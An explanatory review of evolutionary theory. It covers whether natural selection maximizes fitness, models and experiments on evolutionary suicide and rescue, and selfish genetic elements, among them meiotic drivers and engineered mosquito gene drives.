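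Biologists who study life cycles had a similar argument about whether selection maximizes lifetime reproduction or the rate of population growth. Either answer can be right, depending on which ages crowding affects. For example, an early breeder might leave 2 offspring at age 5 and a late breeder 3 at age 10. If crowding raises the death rate equally at every age, the early breeder wins, because without crowding its line grows by about 15 per cent a year and the late breeder's by about 12. If crowding kills only newborns, the late breeder wins, because it can replace itself when one newborn in three survives, whereas the early breeder needs one in two.

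Dieckmann and Ferrière describe the conditions for an optimization principle as mathematically "degenerate", meaning infinitely rare among all possible models. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) likewise conclude that evolution only rarely optimizes ecological systems. Metz and colleagues think optimization principles are common in published models mainly because people simplify. These arguments are persuasive about models, but we can't infer from them how often real populations come close to meeting the condition. A trait that helps its owner in every environment the population can produce will meet it, however complicated the ecology.

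### Best responses

Even where no score ranks all the types, a population can settle at a Nash equilibrium, as the forest of tall trees does. Biologists usually look for an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a trait that no mutant can invade once everyone has it. In principle, they can find one in three steps:

1. Work out the best trait for each possible environment.
2. Work out which environment each trait produces when everyone has it.
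3. Look for a trait that is the best one in the environment it produces.

Gyllenberg and colleagues use this to explain why optimality models often work even though selection seldom has anything to maximize in general. If a population has reached a stable strategy, a biologist can measure its environment, calculate the best trait for that environment and get the right answer. But the calculation can't be used to predict which environment evolution will produce, so it is a poor guide to how fish will evolve under a new fishing regime.

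Gradual evolution can also miss such a state or lead away from it. Birch describes populations that evolve towards a point where any slightly different mutant would do better than everyone else. For example, if medium-sized seeds are the most plentiful where a finch population lives, selection favours medium beaks until so many birds compete for those seeds that both smaller and larger beaks would be better. The population, now at what theorists call a branching point, may then split into two types. Selection reliably brings the population to this point even though individual fitness is at a minimum there.

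### The streetcar theory

Genes can also prevent organisms from having the best available trait, as in the sickle-cell example. The theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein argued in 1996 that such states are temporary. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar whose first several stops depend on genetic details and whose final stop, a Nash equilibrium, depends mainly on which traits are best.

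A new mutation can start mean fitness rising again. In the sickle-cell example, where mean fitness settled at 0.83, an allele that gave all its carriers resistance without anaemia would have a fitness of 1. While rare, it would increase by 20 per cent per generation, and eventually it would replace both older alleles.

This works only if a suitable mutation arises while the trait is still useful. Birch cites the theorists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who expect populations in newly colonized habitats, for example, to be at a temporary stop. If people eliminated malaria before the better allele appeared, the population would never reach the stop it had been heading for. Hammerstein's argument therefore shows where a population can stop permanently, but not that populations usually get there. In his argument, mutation is also as important as selection in producing well-designed organisms.

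### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

Grafen wanted to connect selection to good design without relying on helpful mutations. His Formal Darwinism project links the Price equation, which describes how selection changes gene frequencies, to an "optimization programme" borrowed from economics. The programme specifies a set of possible traits and a quantity to maximize. In the simplest version, that quantity is an individual's expected number of offspring relative to the population average.

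Two definitions connect the two halves. There is *scope for selection* if some inherited score, real or hypothetical, would be expected to change because its bearers differ in fitness. There is *potential for positive selection* if some trait in the set would be favoured if it were present. Grafen proved four links:

- If every individual has the best trait, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, there is potential but no scope.
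- If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes according to how strongly the gene is associated with doing well.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best trait.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that a parent's two alleles are equally likely to be passed on, that all individuals face the same problem, and that selection is not frequency-dependent. Andy Gardner and John Welch have suggested relaxing the last assumption by treating the make-up of the population as part of each individual's environment. The best trait can then change from one generation to the next.

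Birch accepts the proofs but argues that a population with neither scope nor potential need not be at equilibrium. If everyone in a population has one sickle-cell allele and one normal allele, they all have the best trait and the same fitness, so there is neither scope nor potential. Yet if they mate at random, only half of their children will have that combination, and a quarter will have two sickle-cell alleles. Conversely, at the usual sickle-cell equilibrium, gene frequencies stay constant, but there is both scope and potential because some people are much fitter than others.

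Grafen himself had drawn attention to these cases, and in 2014 he conceded that they "call into question the meaning and value of the links". But he still maintained that the links support a general expectation of something close to fitness maximization. Birch thinks this claim is too strong, but in a companion article he offers a more sympathetic reading, in which Grafen, like Hammerstein, has defined a special kind of equilibrium. On that reading, the links do connect equilibrium with the best traits. Whether selection tends to bring populations to such equilibria remains an open question.

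Behavioural ecologists care about this question because they seldom know which genes underlie the behaviour they study. They bet that they can explain the behaviour without knowing its genetics, which Grafen called the phenotypic gambit. Birch argues that this is reasonable as long as they use optimality models to generate hypotheses. A model's prediction that a bird should lay four eggs is worth testing even if no theorem guarantees that selection maximizes fitness. But a good match between prediction and observation is weaker evidence of optimality if the genetic assumptions remain untested.

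### Are organisms designed to maximize inclusive fitness?

In 2006 Grafen extended his links to social behaviour, using inclusive fitness as the quantity that organisms maximize. Stuart West and Gardner argued in 2013 that inclusive fitness is the best candidate for a quantity that all organisms should appear to maximize. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist Edward O. Wilson had already argued in *Nature* in 2010 that inclusive fitness theory works only under narrow assumptions, and more than 130 biologists signed a reply defending it.

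Part of the dispute is about cases where individuals' effects on reproduction can't simply be added together. Suppose two sisters can kill an animal together but not alone, and it will feed four extra offspring. If either had stayed at home, all four would have been lost, so each sister seems to have caused all four. Adding up their effects then counts the same offspring twice. Defenders of inclusive fitness respond by using statistical averages, as Fisher did for the effects of alleles. Those averages can change as the behaviour becomes more common, which makes it harder to treat inclusive fitness as a fixed target for an individual.

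In *Does Evolution Lead to Maximizing Behavior?* (2015), Laurent Lehmann, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull modelled a population divided into small groups. They found the states that no mutant can invade and asked whether individuals in those states behave as if pursuing a goal of their own. They found no simple goal for which this was true in general. Instead, the invasion fitness of an allele reaches a maximum in these states, and it depends on how the allele's carriers fare over many generations. For example, the chance that a helpful individual has helpful neighbours depends on how well earlier groups of helpers did, which no individual can affect.

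If selection is weak, this complication becomes negligible. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull found that individuals then behave as if they were maximizing a weighted sum of their own payoffs and those of others in their group. The weights depend on relatedness and on how strongly neighbours compete.

The two sides have since moved closer. Samuel Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness Is an Indispensable Approximation for Understanding Organismal Design*, accept that nobody has proved inclusive-fitness maximization in a fully general model, but defend it as a practical framework that biologists studying social behaviour could hardly do without. Lehmann and François Rousset (2020), in *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?*, supply some of the missing mathematics. They show that when selection is weak and no mutant can invade, each individual appears to maximize its own inclusive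 fitness, given that all the others do the same. When selection is strong, they can assign a maximized inclusive fitness only to all carriers of an allele as a group, because this fitness depends on past events that no single carrier controls.

Weak selection is a plausible assumption for many small differences in behaviour, but a poor one for an allele with effects as large as those of the sickle-cell allele.

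## Can adaptation drive a population to extinction?

In the consumer model, selection favoured ever more intensive harvesting, and each new type left less food than the one before. The consumers survived because the resource could grow back from any level. But in many real populations, animals at low density may fail to find mates or lose the protection of a crowd, and below some threshold they leave too few young to replace themselves. Ecologists call this an *Allee effect*. Adaptation can drive a population to extinction if it has an Allee effect or feeds on a population that does.

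The review *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) discusses how adaptation itself can make a viable population unable to persist. Biologists often explain extinction instead by a species' failure to adapt to a change in its environment.

### Prey that evolve too much caution

The ecologists Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams published the earliest model of evolutionary suicide in 1994. Vitale and Kisdi, in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, explain how it works and extend it. Each prey animal inherits a level of foraging effort. More foraging brings more food and therefore more young, but also more exposure to predators. The number of predators is fixed, because they live mainly on something else. A predator that has made a catch needs time to eat and digest it, so when prey are plentiful most predators are busy and each prey animal is fairly safe. The growth rate of the prey is:

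growth rate = B(c) − d − δn − cβp ÷ (1 + cβhn)

Here c is foraging effort, B(c) the birth rate, n the density of prey and p the density of predators. Together, d and δn give the deaths from other causes, which increase with crowding. The last term is predation, where β measures how easily predators catch prey and h is the time they spend handling each catch. The share of predators searching at any moment is 1 ÷ (1 + cβhn).

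Suppose that p is 0.6 and that the prey have the values Matsuda and Abrams used, with B(c) = c ÷ (1 + c), d = 0.1, δ = 0.25, and β and h both 1. The model then gives:

| Foraging effort | Stable prey density | Density below which the prey die out | Predators searching | Predation death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.05 | 0.98 | 6% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 1.82 | 1.04 | 8% | 0.30 |
| 4.55 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 14% | 0.39 |
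| 4 | None | They always die out | – | – |

At a foraging effort of 6, an animal that forages slightly less loses 0.02 births per unit of effort but avoids 0.05 deaths, so cautious prey spread. They are also harder to catch, which leaves more of the predators hungry and searching. Each animal's risk of being eaten therefore rises, even though it exposes itself less than its ancestors did, and the greater danger favours still more caution. As foraging effort falls, the stable density falls and the density needed for survival rises. The two densities meet at an effort of about 4.55, and any population that forages less than that dies out.

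The result depends on the predators having other food. If they ate only this prey, their numbers would fall as it declined, easing the danger, and Matsuda and Abrams found no evolutionary suicide in that case. Vitale and Kisdi studied the cases in between by adding a second prey species. Evolutionary suicide remained possible, sometimes indirectly, with the original prey's evolution letting the second species invade and the invasion then making the original prey's extinction possible. They also showed that in the original model, prey can drive themselves extinct only by foraging less, not by foraging more.

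### Why the collapse is sudden

Just before going extinct, the prey in the table are still at about two thirds of their earlier density. Mats Gyllenberg, Kalle Parvinen and Ulf Dieckmann proved in 2002 that evolutionary suicide always requires such an abrupt transition. Gyllenberg writes in an article for general readers that the population goes extinct from a relatively high density, and that a species that gradually becomes rarer must be dying out by some other mechanism.

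To see why, suppose a population shrank smoothly to nothing as its trait approached some limit. Just short of the limit, almost no individuals would remain, so a mutant beyond it would live in a nearly empty habitat. But a type beyond the limit can't replace itself even in an empty habitat, so the mutant would die out and evolution would stop short of the limit.

With an Allee effect, a mutant beyond the limit can spread at first because it is born into a dense population. Among prey with an effort of 4.55, a mutant with an effort of 4 has a growth rate of about 0.03, because the other prey occupy many of the predators. The mutants spread until few of the other prey remain, and a population made up only of these mutants cannot survive.

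### Extinction while selection maximizes something

Parvinen and Dieckmann showed that extinction can follow even when selection has something to maximize, which it does not for these prey. Their first model is a fuller version of the consumer model, with a resource that settles at a density of 1 when left alone but dies out if its density falls below 0.125. Consumers that harvest more intensively always have the advantage.

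In one version, consumers also die from fights with one another. As harvesting intensity rises from 1 to 4.28, the resource falls from 0.96 to 0.29. Then the stable state vanishes, as it did for the prey, and both populations die out. Parvinen and Dieckmann class this version as non-optimizing, although it passes the looser test of Metz and colleagues.

Without the fights, only the average amount of food matters, and selection is optimizing by either standard. Evolutionary suicide is still possible, because a population can cycle instead of staying in a steady state. It had seemed to be ruled out because Gyllenberg and Parvinen proved in 2001 that a stable and an unstable steady state cannot collide under these conditions. At a harvesting intensity of 0.15, the densities of consumers and resource are steady, but by 0.2234 they cycle regularly. The consumers multiply until they have eaten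 most of the resource, then starve, and the resource recovers. The swings widen as harvesting intensifies. Beyond an intensity of about 0.2238, the resource falls too low to recover, and the consumers starve after it. Consumers that fight can harvest about 19 times as intensively before they collapse, because the fights keep their numbers down.

Parvinen and Dieckmann argue that adaptation can drive a population to extinction if the most efficient consumer is too efficient for its resource to survive. Ecologists might expect the opposite from the R* rule, under which the type that can live on the least food wins.

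In their second model, the evolving trait is the growth rate itself, s:

density in the next generation = s × density² × e^(−density)

The density is squared because animals at low density have trouble finding mates, and the last factor represents crowding. A type with an s of 11 always leaves 10 per cent more offspring than a type with an s of 10, however common either is. Selection is therefore frequency-independent, and s keeps rising. As it rises, the population begins to fluctuate and eventually becomes chaotic. The largest possible generation always follows a density of 2, and the table shows what happens after that generation.

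| Growth rate s | Density after a generation at 2 | Density one generation later | Density needed for replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.31 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 8.1 | 0.29 | 0.072 |
| 19.63 | 10.6 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 0.047 | 0.053 |

A faster-growing population can recover from lower numbers, as the last column shows, so in one respect evolution makes it safer. But its booms get bigger, and the overcrowding after each one causes a deeper crash. Once s passes about 19.63, a crash can take the population below the density it needs, and it never recovers. Dieckmann and Ferrière had already warned that evolution could gradually improve a population's viability and still end in sudden collapse.

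In these models, it is hard to describe extinction as a breakdown of the optimizer, because selection reliably raises harvesting intensity or growth rate until the population dies out. Selection fails only if it is judged by whether the population persists, and persistence has no effect on which type wins within the population.

### Cheating bacteria

Researchers have looked for evolutionary suicide mainly in microbes that depend on a shared product. When cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starve, they gather and build fruiting bodies, where some of them turn into tough spores. Cheating strains don't make the signals needed for this and form few or no spores on their own. When mixed with cooperators, they use the cooperators' signals and produce more than their share of the spores.

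Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer tested three such cheaters in 2001 and 2002, in an experiment described on the project page *MyxoEE-2*. Each mixture started with 1 per cent cheaters and the rest cooperators, and went through five cycles of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation. Some cheaters coexisted with cooperators, because each did relatively well when rare. In other mixtures, the cheaters became so common that the population crashed.

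Accounts of what happened after the crashes differ. According to Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'*, the whole population died out in most of the mixtures. The project page highlights crashes in which the cheaters died out but cooperators persisted, so the population survived. In one mixture, a single mutation turned a cheater back into a cooperator. This new strain, which the researchers called Phoenix, displaced the original cooperators, and the cheater it came from could not exploit it.

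Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) tested this more directly in *Putting theory to the test*. They used *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that secretes enzymes to digest protein outside the cell, and fed it gelatin. Cheaters lacking the gene *lasR* make none of these enzymes and can't grow on gelatin alone, but they live well on what other cells digest. In flasks, the cheaters increased from 1 to 4.3 per cent of a mixed culture in 36 hours.

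Bacteria in a flask stop growing when the food runs out, so a collapse is hard to see. Lynn and colleagues therefore used a chemostat, a vessel where fresh medium flows in and culture flows out at the same rate. Cells had to double about every 5.8 hours to avoid being washed away. Two cultures of cooperators held a steady density for eight days. Four cultures that started with 10 per cent cheaters all declined, and three of them fell below the limit of detection. In those three, the share of non-producers rose to about 80 per cent. The fourth fell to about a sixth of the density of the cooperator-only cultures, although its cheaters became less common.

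The researchers grew the cooperators alone under the same conditions, so they could attribute the collapse to the cheaters rather than the chemostat. They had added the cheaters themselves, but new non-producers also arose by mutation in the cultures of cooperators, reaching 3 and 5 per cent by the end. In one mixed culture, a new non-producer seems to have displaced the added cheaters. Each step of the process can therefore happen without intervention, though nobody observed a single culture go from its first cheater to extinction.

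*Manipulating multi-level selection in a fungal entomopathogen reveals social conflicts* (2024) describes an experiment with a fungus that kills aphids. The researchers added no cheaters at the start and passed the fungus through aphids for seven rounds. In a treatment designed to strengthen competition within each host, four lines died out because their spores no longer caused infections. This is consistent with a takeover by strains that had stopped putting resources into virulence or spore production, but doesn't prove one. Another treatment lost six lines to bacterial contamination, so extinction in the laboratory isn't always caused by adaptation.

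### Bacteria that poison themselves

Populations can also destroy themselves without evolving. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a medium containing 1 per cent glucose. The bacteria turned the glucose into acids, which lowered the pH from neutral to about 4, and after 24 hours no living cells remained. When the researchers added enough buffer to keep the pH from falling so far, the bacteria survived.

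At an intermediate amount of buffer, dense cultures died and sparse ones survived, the reverse of an Allee effect. Diluting the survivors into fresh medium every day made the population swing between high and low densities. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt saved the bacteria by slowing their growth. Ratzke and colleagues tested 21 soil strains that they had picked from a larger collection because they strongly changed the pH. Five killed themselves in weakly buffered medium but survived in strongly buffered medium. Because of how the strains were selected, this proportion is not an estimate for soil bacteria in general.

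The same bacteria, with the same inherited traits, grew and then died within a day. No type replaced another, so this was not evolutionary suicide, although it looks similar. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that the bacteria evolved to acidify their surroundings because a cell that burns glucose quickly outcompetes its slower neighbours, even if all of them die later. The buffer experiments show only that acid killed the bacteria. To test the speculation, researchers would have to mix fast and slow acidifiers and show that the fast ones take over a population that would have survived without them.

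### Looking for cases in nature

There is little evidence from wild populations, despite all the models. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* still describes theorists' routes to extinction as "hypothetical scenarios". Most species that ever lived are extinct, and Parvinen and Dieckmann think evolutionary suicide may be a fairly common cause, but they admit that the fossil record can't distinguish it from other causes.

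When adaptation drives a population to extinction, no population is left to study. Fossils might show that a trait was changing before a species disappeared, but a deer species whose antlers were getting larger may have died out because the climate changed. To make the case for evolutionary suicide, a biologist would need evidence that the trait was inherited, that it spread because of an advantage within the population, and that the population could have survived in the same environment if the trait had stayed the same. Lynn and colleagues got the last kind of evidence by growing cooperators alone, which can't be done with an extinct species.

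Detecting a population on its way to extinction is not much easier. In models where a stable and an unstable state collide, the population often declines smoothly before it collapses. A conservation manager would notice the decline, but it could have many causes. In Parvinen and Dieckmann's optimizing models, the warning is a change in the size or rhythm of the population's fluctuations, which could be easy to miss in a short series of counts.

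In an intermediate case, called *evolutionary trapping*, the environment does change, but selection prevents the population from adapting. For example, in the harsher climate imagined earlier, defectors leave only 0.8 offspring each, so a population of them shrinks, whereas cooperators on their own would leave 1.6 each and survive. But a rare cooperator among defectors leaves only 0.4, so selection keeps removing the type that could have saved the population. The change in climate kills this population, but earlier selection made it vulnerable.

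### What protects populations

If selection so readily favours more intensive harvesting, it is surprising that so many populations survive. The simplest protection is that traits have drawbacks. A consumer that harvests more intensively may use more energy or die younger, and its advantage can disappear before the population reaches the extinction threshold.

Selection on other traits can also make a population more stable. Parvinen and Brännström (2016), in *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics*, modelled animals that compete for sites, as apple maggots compete for fruits to lay their eggs in. At first the animals settle anywhere, so many sites become overcrowded and the population fluctuates chaotically. If animals can reproduce only when alone on a site, selection favours those that settle only in empty sites, which stabilizes the population. In some versions of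 the model, though, the evolution of choosiness leads to extinction.

Cannibalism can prevent adaptation from driving a population to extinction. Hin and de Roos (2019), in *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, modelled predators that compete with their future prey when young, as many fish do. A body suited to feeding when young is worse for hunting later. Without cannibalism, selection specialized the predators for one life stage at the expense of the other until they died out, and they could not return because they did too badly in the neglected stage. When adults also ate their own young, selection favoured a compromise between the two stages and the predators could persist.

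Cooperators sometimes evolve defences against cheaters. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes experiments in which *Myxococcus* cooperators that had lived with cheaters for a long time evolved to suppress them, possibly by producing a toxin. *Pseudomonas* cooperators make cyanide, which the cheaters can't break down.

Most of the models and chemostats in which populations collapse are well mixed, so all the organisms share the same environment. In nature, organisms mostly affect their neighbours. Abs, Leman and Ferrière (2020), in *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, simulated soil microbes that secrete enzymes to digest dead matter. In a single well-mixed patch of about ten cells, strains that produced less enzyme always spread, and most of the ten simulated populations evolved to the lowest viable production and died out. Enzyme production could persist when the researchers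 linked 100 patches, let some cells move to neighbouring patches, and let chance disturbances occasionally empty a patch. Slow diffusion of the digested food also mattered, because it kept much of the food near the microbes whose enzymes had released it.

Limited movement also means that neighbours tend to be relatives, which favours restraint by Hamilton's rule. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) studies an extreme form, using *E. coli* engineered to burst in the presence of an antibiotic and release an enzyme that destroys the drug. Cheaters also burst, but release no enzyme. The paper's theory predicts that such sacrifice can evolve if bacteria repeatedly split into very small groups. When a single cell founds a group, all the beneficiaries are its descendants, and a group founded by a cheater contains no enzyme producers to exploit.

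The loss of self-destructive populations is itself a form of selection. Suppose a species lives in many separate patches, and a greedy type destroys every patch it reaches. If greedy migrants from each doomed patch invade an average of 0.8 healthy patches before their own patch collapses, the greedy type disappears and cooperators resettle the empty patches. If they invade an average of 1.2, the greedy type spreads through the whole species. Selection between populations can therefore stop the greedy type when collapse is fast and migration is rare, but not when collapse is slow or migration is frequent, because greedy migrants then reach enough new patches before the old ones collapse.

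Researchers can build this process into an experiment. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (2025) describes one in which 48 bacterial cultures, divided into six sets of eight, had to complete a life cycle ten times. When a culture failed, the researchers replaced it with a randomly chosen surviving culture from the same set. Unlike in a single chemostat, persistence therefore affects which types leave descendants.

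Populations prone to evolutionary suicide have probably already gone extinct, so living species are a poor sample for judging how often it happens.

### When selection saves a population

Selection can also save a population from extinction. In *evolutionary rescue*, a population declines because its environment has become harsher, then adapts quickly enough to recover. Suppose 10,000 insects are exposed to a new pesticide. Ten are resistant and leave 1.2 offspring each, while the rest leave 0.8. The population falls for 18 generations, to about 450, by which time most of the insects are resistant. It returns to 10,000 about 38 generations after the exposure began.

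Adaptation rescues a population only if it happens before the population dies out. If the population had started with 1,000 insects, it might have had a single resistant one, which could easily have died by accident. Shrinking populations also tend to adapt more slowly, as *Demographic feedbacks during evolutionary rescue can slow or speed adaptive evolution* (2024) explains, so a decline can reduce the chance of the adaptation that would stop the decline.

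In a model from *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* (2021), a population can sometimes recover even when its numbers are so low that an Allee effect would seem to rule out rescue, because evolution can make the extinct state unstable.

In both the insects and the overcautious prey, selection favors the type that leaves more offspring under current conditions. A resistant insect would do just as well if all the others were resistant too, so the spread of resistance helps the population. But a cautious prey animal depends on bolder ones to keep the predators busy, and the bolder ones disappear as caution spreads.

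## How do genes that harm their carriers spread?

The overcautious prey and the greedy consumers ruined their populations, but each left more offspring than its neighbours. Some genes, by contrast, spread even though they reduce the number of offspring left by every organism that carries them. Biologists call these genes selfish genetic elements, which are stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission while harming the organism.

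### Fair inheritance and drive

Most animals and plants have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and put only one of them into each egg or sperm. Each copy normally has a 50 per cent chance of reaching a given offspring. When the odds are even, an allele (a version of a gene) can become more common only by chance or by helping its carriers or their relatives reproduce.

Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, describe two main ways around fair inheritance. Transposable elements insert extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, and are the largest single part of many genomes. Meiotic drivers reach more than half of the offspring by disabling or outcompeting the eggs, sperm or spores that lack them. They are named after meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. In the fungus *Podospora*, for example, a driver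 makes a toxin that spreads to all the developing spores and an antidote that stays inside the spores with the driver, so the other spores die.

A short calculation shows when a rare driver will spread. Suppose that organisms without it leave 2 offspring each, which keeps a sexual population steady. A carrier leaves 2(1 − c) offspring, where c is the cost of the driver. While the driver is rare, nearly every carrier has just one copy and passes it to a fraction k of its offspring. Each copy therefore leaves 2k(1 − c) copies in the next generation, and the driver spreads if:

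2k(1 − c) > 1

A rare gene spreads if 2k(1 − c) is greater than 1, where k is the fraction of a carrier's offspring that inherit the gene and c is the fraction by which it reduces the number of offspring. With fair inheritance, k is 1/2, so the gene can't spread if it reduces the number of offspring at all. If k is 0.9 and c is 0.3, 2k(1 − c) is 1.26, so the gene increases by 26 per cent per generation even though each carrier leaves 30 per cent fewer offspring than a non-carrier. If every offspring inherited the gene, it could spread whenever c was less than 1/2.

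Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, derive the same condition in different notation. They also show that if two copies do no more harm than one, a driver that meets the condition takes over completely. With the numbers above, this takes about 20 generations from a start of 1 per cent:

| Generation | Driver's share of gene copies | Mean fitness (non-carriers = 1) |
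|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.94 |
| 15 | 37% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 96% | 0.70 |

Once every organism has two copies of the driver, it loses its transmission advantage because there is no other allele left to displace, but it still reduces its carriers' fitness. Mean fitness could not have fallen in this one-locus model if inheritance had been fair.

### The t haplotype in mice

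The t haplotype in house mice is one of the best-studied drivers. It is a block of genes on chromosome 17 that mice inherit together, because five inverted stretches of DNA keep it from mixing with the normal version. A male with one copy passes it to 90 to 100 per cent of his offspring. Genes in the block appear to impair the swimming of all his sperm, but the sperm that carry the block also have a protein that partly corrects the fault.

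Mice with two copies of the block die or are sterile, depending on the variant. This limits its spread, because the more common the block becomes, the more offspring inherit it from both parents. Suppose that males pass it to 90 per cent of their offspring and females to 50 per cent, that one copy is harmless and that two copies are lethal. Its frequency then stabilizes with two thirds of adults carrying it and one embryo in five dying. In real populations, according to Presgraves and colleagues, between 0 and about 30 per cent of mice carry it, so something else must also limit its spread.

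### Drivers that distort the sex ratio

In flies and mammals, sperm with an X chromosome produce daughters and sperm with a Y chromosome produce sons. A gene on the X can spread by killing the sperm that carry a Y, but if it spreads too far, the population runs out of males. In 1967 Hamilton showed with a mathematical model that an X chromosome that males pass to all their offspring soon drives the population extinct.

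Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, reran Hamilton's model with weaker drivers. When a driver reached all of a male's offspring, the population grew briefly, because more of it was female, and then collapsed. Drivers that reached 80 or 90 per cent of a male's offspring caused extinction more slowly. At 60 or 70 per cent, the population kept growing. The threshold for extinction was 75 per cent. If a male can father at most four surviving young, he needs one son among them to replace himself, so the number of males falls when fewer than a quarter of the young are sons. The threshold was higher under some other assumptions.

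Meng and Yamashita studied *Stellate*, a gene on the X chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. When the fly's usual defences against the gene are missing, its protein collects in the cells that will produce Y-bearing sperm. A second uneven cell division then spares about half of those sperm. On average, 73 per cent of the working sperm carry an X, and Meng and Yamashita suggest that this built-in weakness lets the gene avoid "suicidal success". Their model shows that weak drive is safer for the population, but it doesn't explain why a stronger version wouldn't displace the weak one, since strong drivers take over faster. For the weak version to persist, strong drive would need some other disadvantage, or selection would have to act between populations.

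Price, Hurst and Wedell (2010), in *Polyandry prevents extinction*, tested the danger in another fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Some males have a driving X chromosome called SR, which kills all their Y-bearing sperm, so they father only daughters. The researchers let females in some populations mate with several males (polyandry) and restricted females in others to a single mate. University of Exeter's *Does promiscuity prevent extinction?* reports that five of the twelve single-mating populations died out within 15 generations, one of them within nine, because they had no males left. None of the populations with multiple mating died out, and SR was much rarer in them.

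Multiple mating protects a population because SR males produce only half as many sperm as normal males. That is enough to fertilize a female's eggs if she mates only once, but if she also mates with a normal male, his sperm outnumber the SR male's. *X chromosome drive is constrained by sexual selection and influences ornament evolution* (2023) reports the same pattern for a similar driver in stalk-eyed flies. Over 11 generations, the driver became more common when researchers kept the flies in pairs, but declined when males could compete.

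According to *Ancient gene drives* (2019), SR reaches a frequency of about 30 per cent in wild *D. pseudoobscura* near the border between the United States and Mexico and becomes rarer northwards until it disappears in Canada. This pattern has been stable for at least 80 years. Price, Bretman and colleagues (2014), in *Does polyandry control population sex ratio via regulation of a selfish gene?*, found that multiple mating becomes more common towards the north, where SR is rare, and that this difference is inherited. That fits the laboratory result, although climate and much else also change with latitude.

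### A driver built to destroy a population

Researchers have also built drivers. *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) describes one in *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that spreads malaria in Africa. The researchers inserted it into *doublesex*, a gene that females need to develop normally. The driver produces an enzyme that cuts the normal gene on the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the driver across. Males with one copy passed it to 96 per cent of their offspring, and females to 99 per cent. Females with two copies couldn't bite or lay eggs, but males with two copies were as fertile as normal males.

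Females with one copy produced about half as many larvae as normal females. The left side of the condition for spread is therefore about 2 × 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.99, for females and 2 × 0.96 × 1, or 1.92, for males. A rare driver is equally common in both sexes, so its growth factor is the average of these two values, about 1.45.

Kyrou and colleagues set up two cages of 600 mosquitoes, in each of which 150 males had one copy of the driver. They started each generation from up to 650 randomly chosen eggs, without favouring carriers. In one cage, every mosquito carried the driver by generation 7, and generation 8 produced no eggs. The other cage reached these stages in generations 11 and 12. In *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* (2021), the same driver eliminated populations in large indoor cages within a year.

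Because people designed this driver to make populations collapse, the experiments don't show how often such genes evolve. But they do show that a gene can keep spreading while it wipes out the population that carries it. The driver spread because of how cells repaired cut DNA, and its effect on later generations of mosquitoes didn't slow it until no fertile females were left.

A small change in a driver's growth factor can stop it from spreading. *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (2025) describes a construct that passes to nearly all offspring but makes every daughter that inherits it sterile. Its growth factor is just under 2 in males and 0 in females, which averages just under 1, so it should gradually disappear after a release.

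The *doublesex* driver is also less robust than the first cage experiments suggested. Morianou, Phillimore and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering resilient gene drives for sustainable malaria control*, generated thousands of mutations at the site the enzyme cuts, looking for any that blocked the cut but left the gene working. They found one that blocks it fully and one that blocks it partly. When they introduced the fully resistant version into cages, it rose to between 74 and 87 per cent of the non-driver copies of the gene within eight generations, and the driver declined. With the partly resistant version, the driver stayed common and reduced egg and larval production by about 40 per cent, but the population survived.

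Morianou and colleagues calculated that a driver with a single target reliably escapes resistance only in populations of up to about 600 mosquitoes. Estimates for natural populations range from one million to 200 million. A new version that cuts *doublesex* in two places eliminated caged populations in seven and eight generations. Their model predicts that three targets would be enough to escape resistance in wild populations.

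Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild. Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads, Africa needs data on gene-edited mosquitos* (2026) reports that Burkina Faso suspended the work of Target Malaria, an international research consortium, in August 2025. The consortium had just released a small number of modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive.

### Suppressors and the parliament of genes

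Natural drivers also meet resistance from other genes. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* can kill Y-bearing sperm, so that more than 80 per cent of a male's offspring are daughters. Biologists rarely see this because a gene on another chromosome, *Nmy*, usually silences *Dox*. *Nmy* originated as a copy of *Dox*, and it produces small RNA molecules that cause the cell to destroy matching RNA made from *Dox*. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, surveyed 90 strains of *D. melanogaster* and found that suppressors of another sperm-killing driver were widespread.

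Biologists have probably missed many drivers because suppressors hide them. *Selfish genetic elements* (2018) explains that a hidden driver often shows up only in hybrids, which can inherit the driver without its suppressor.

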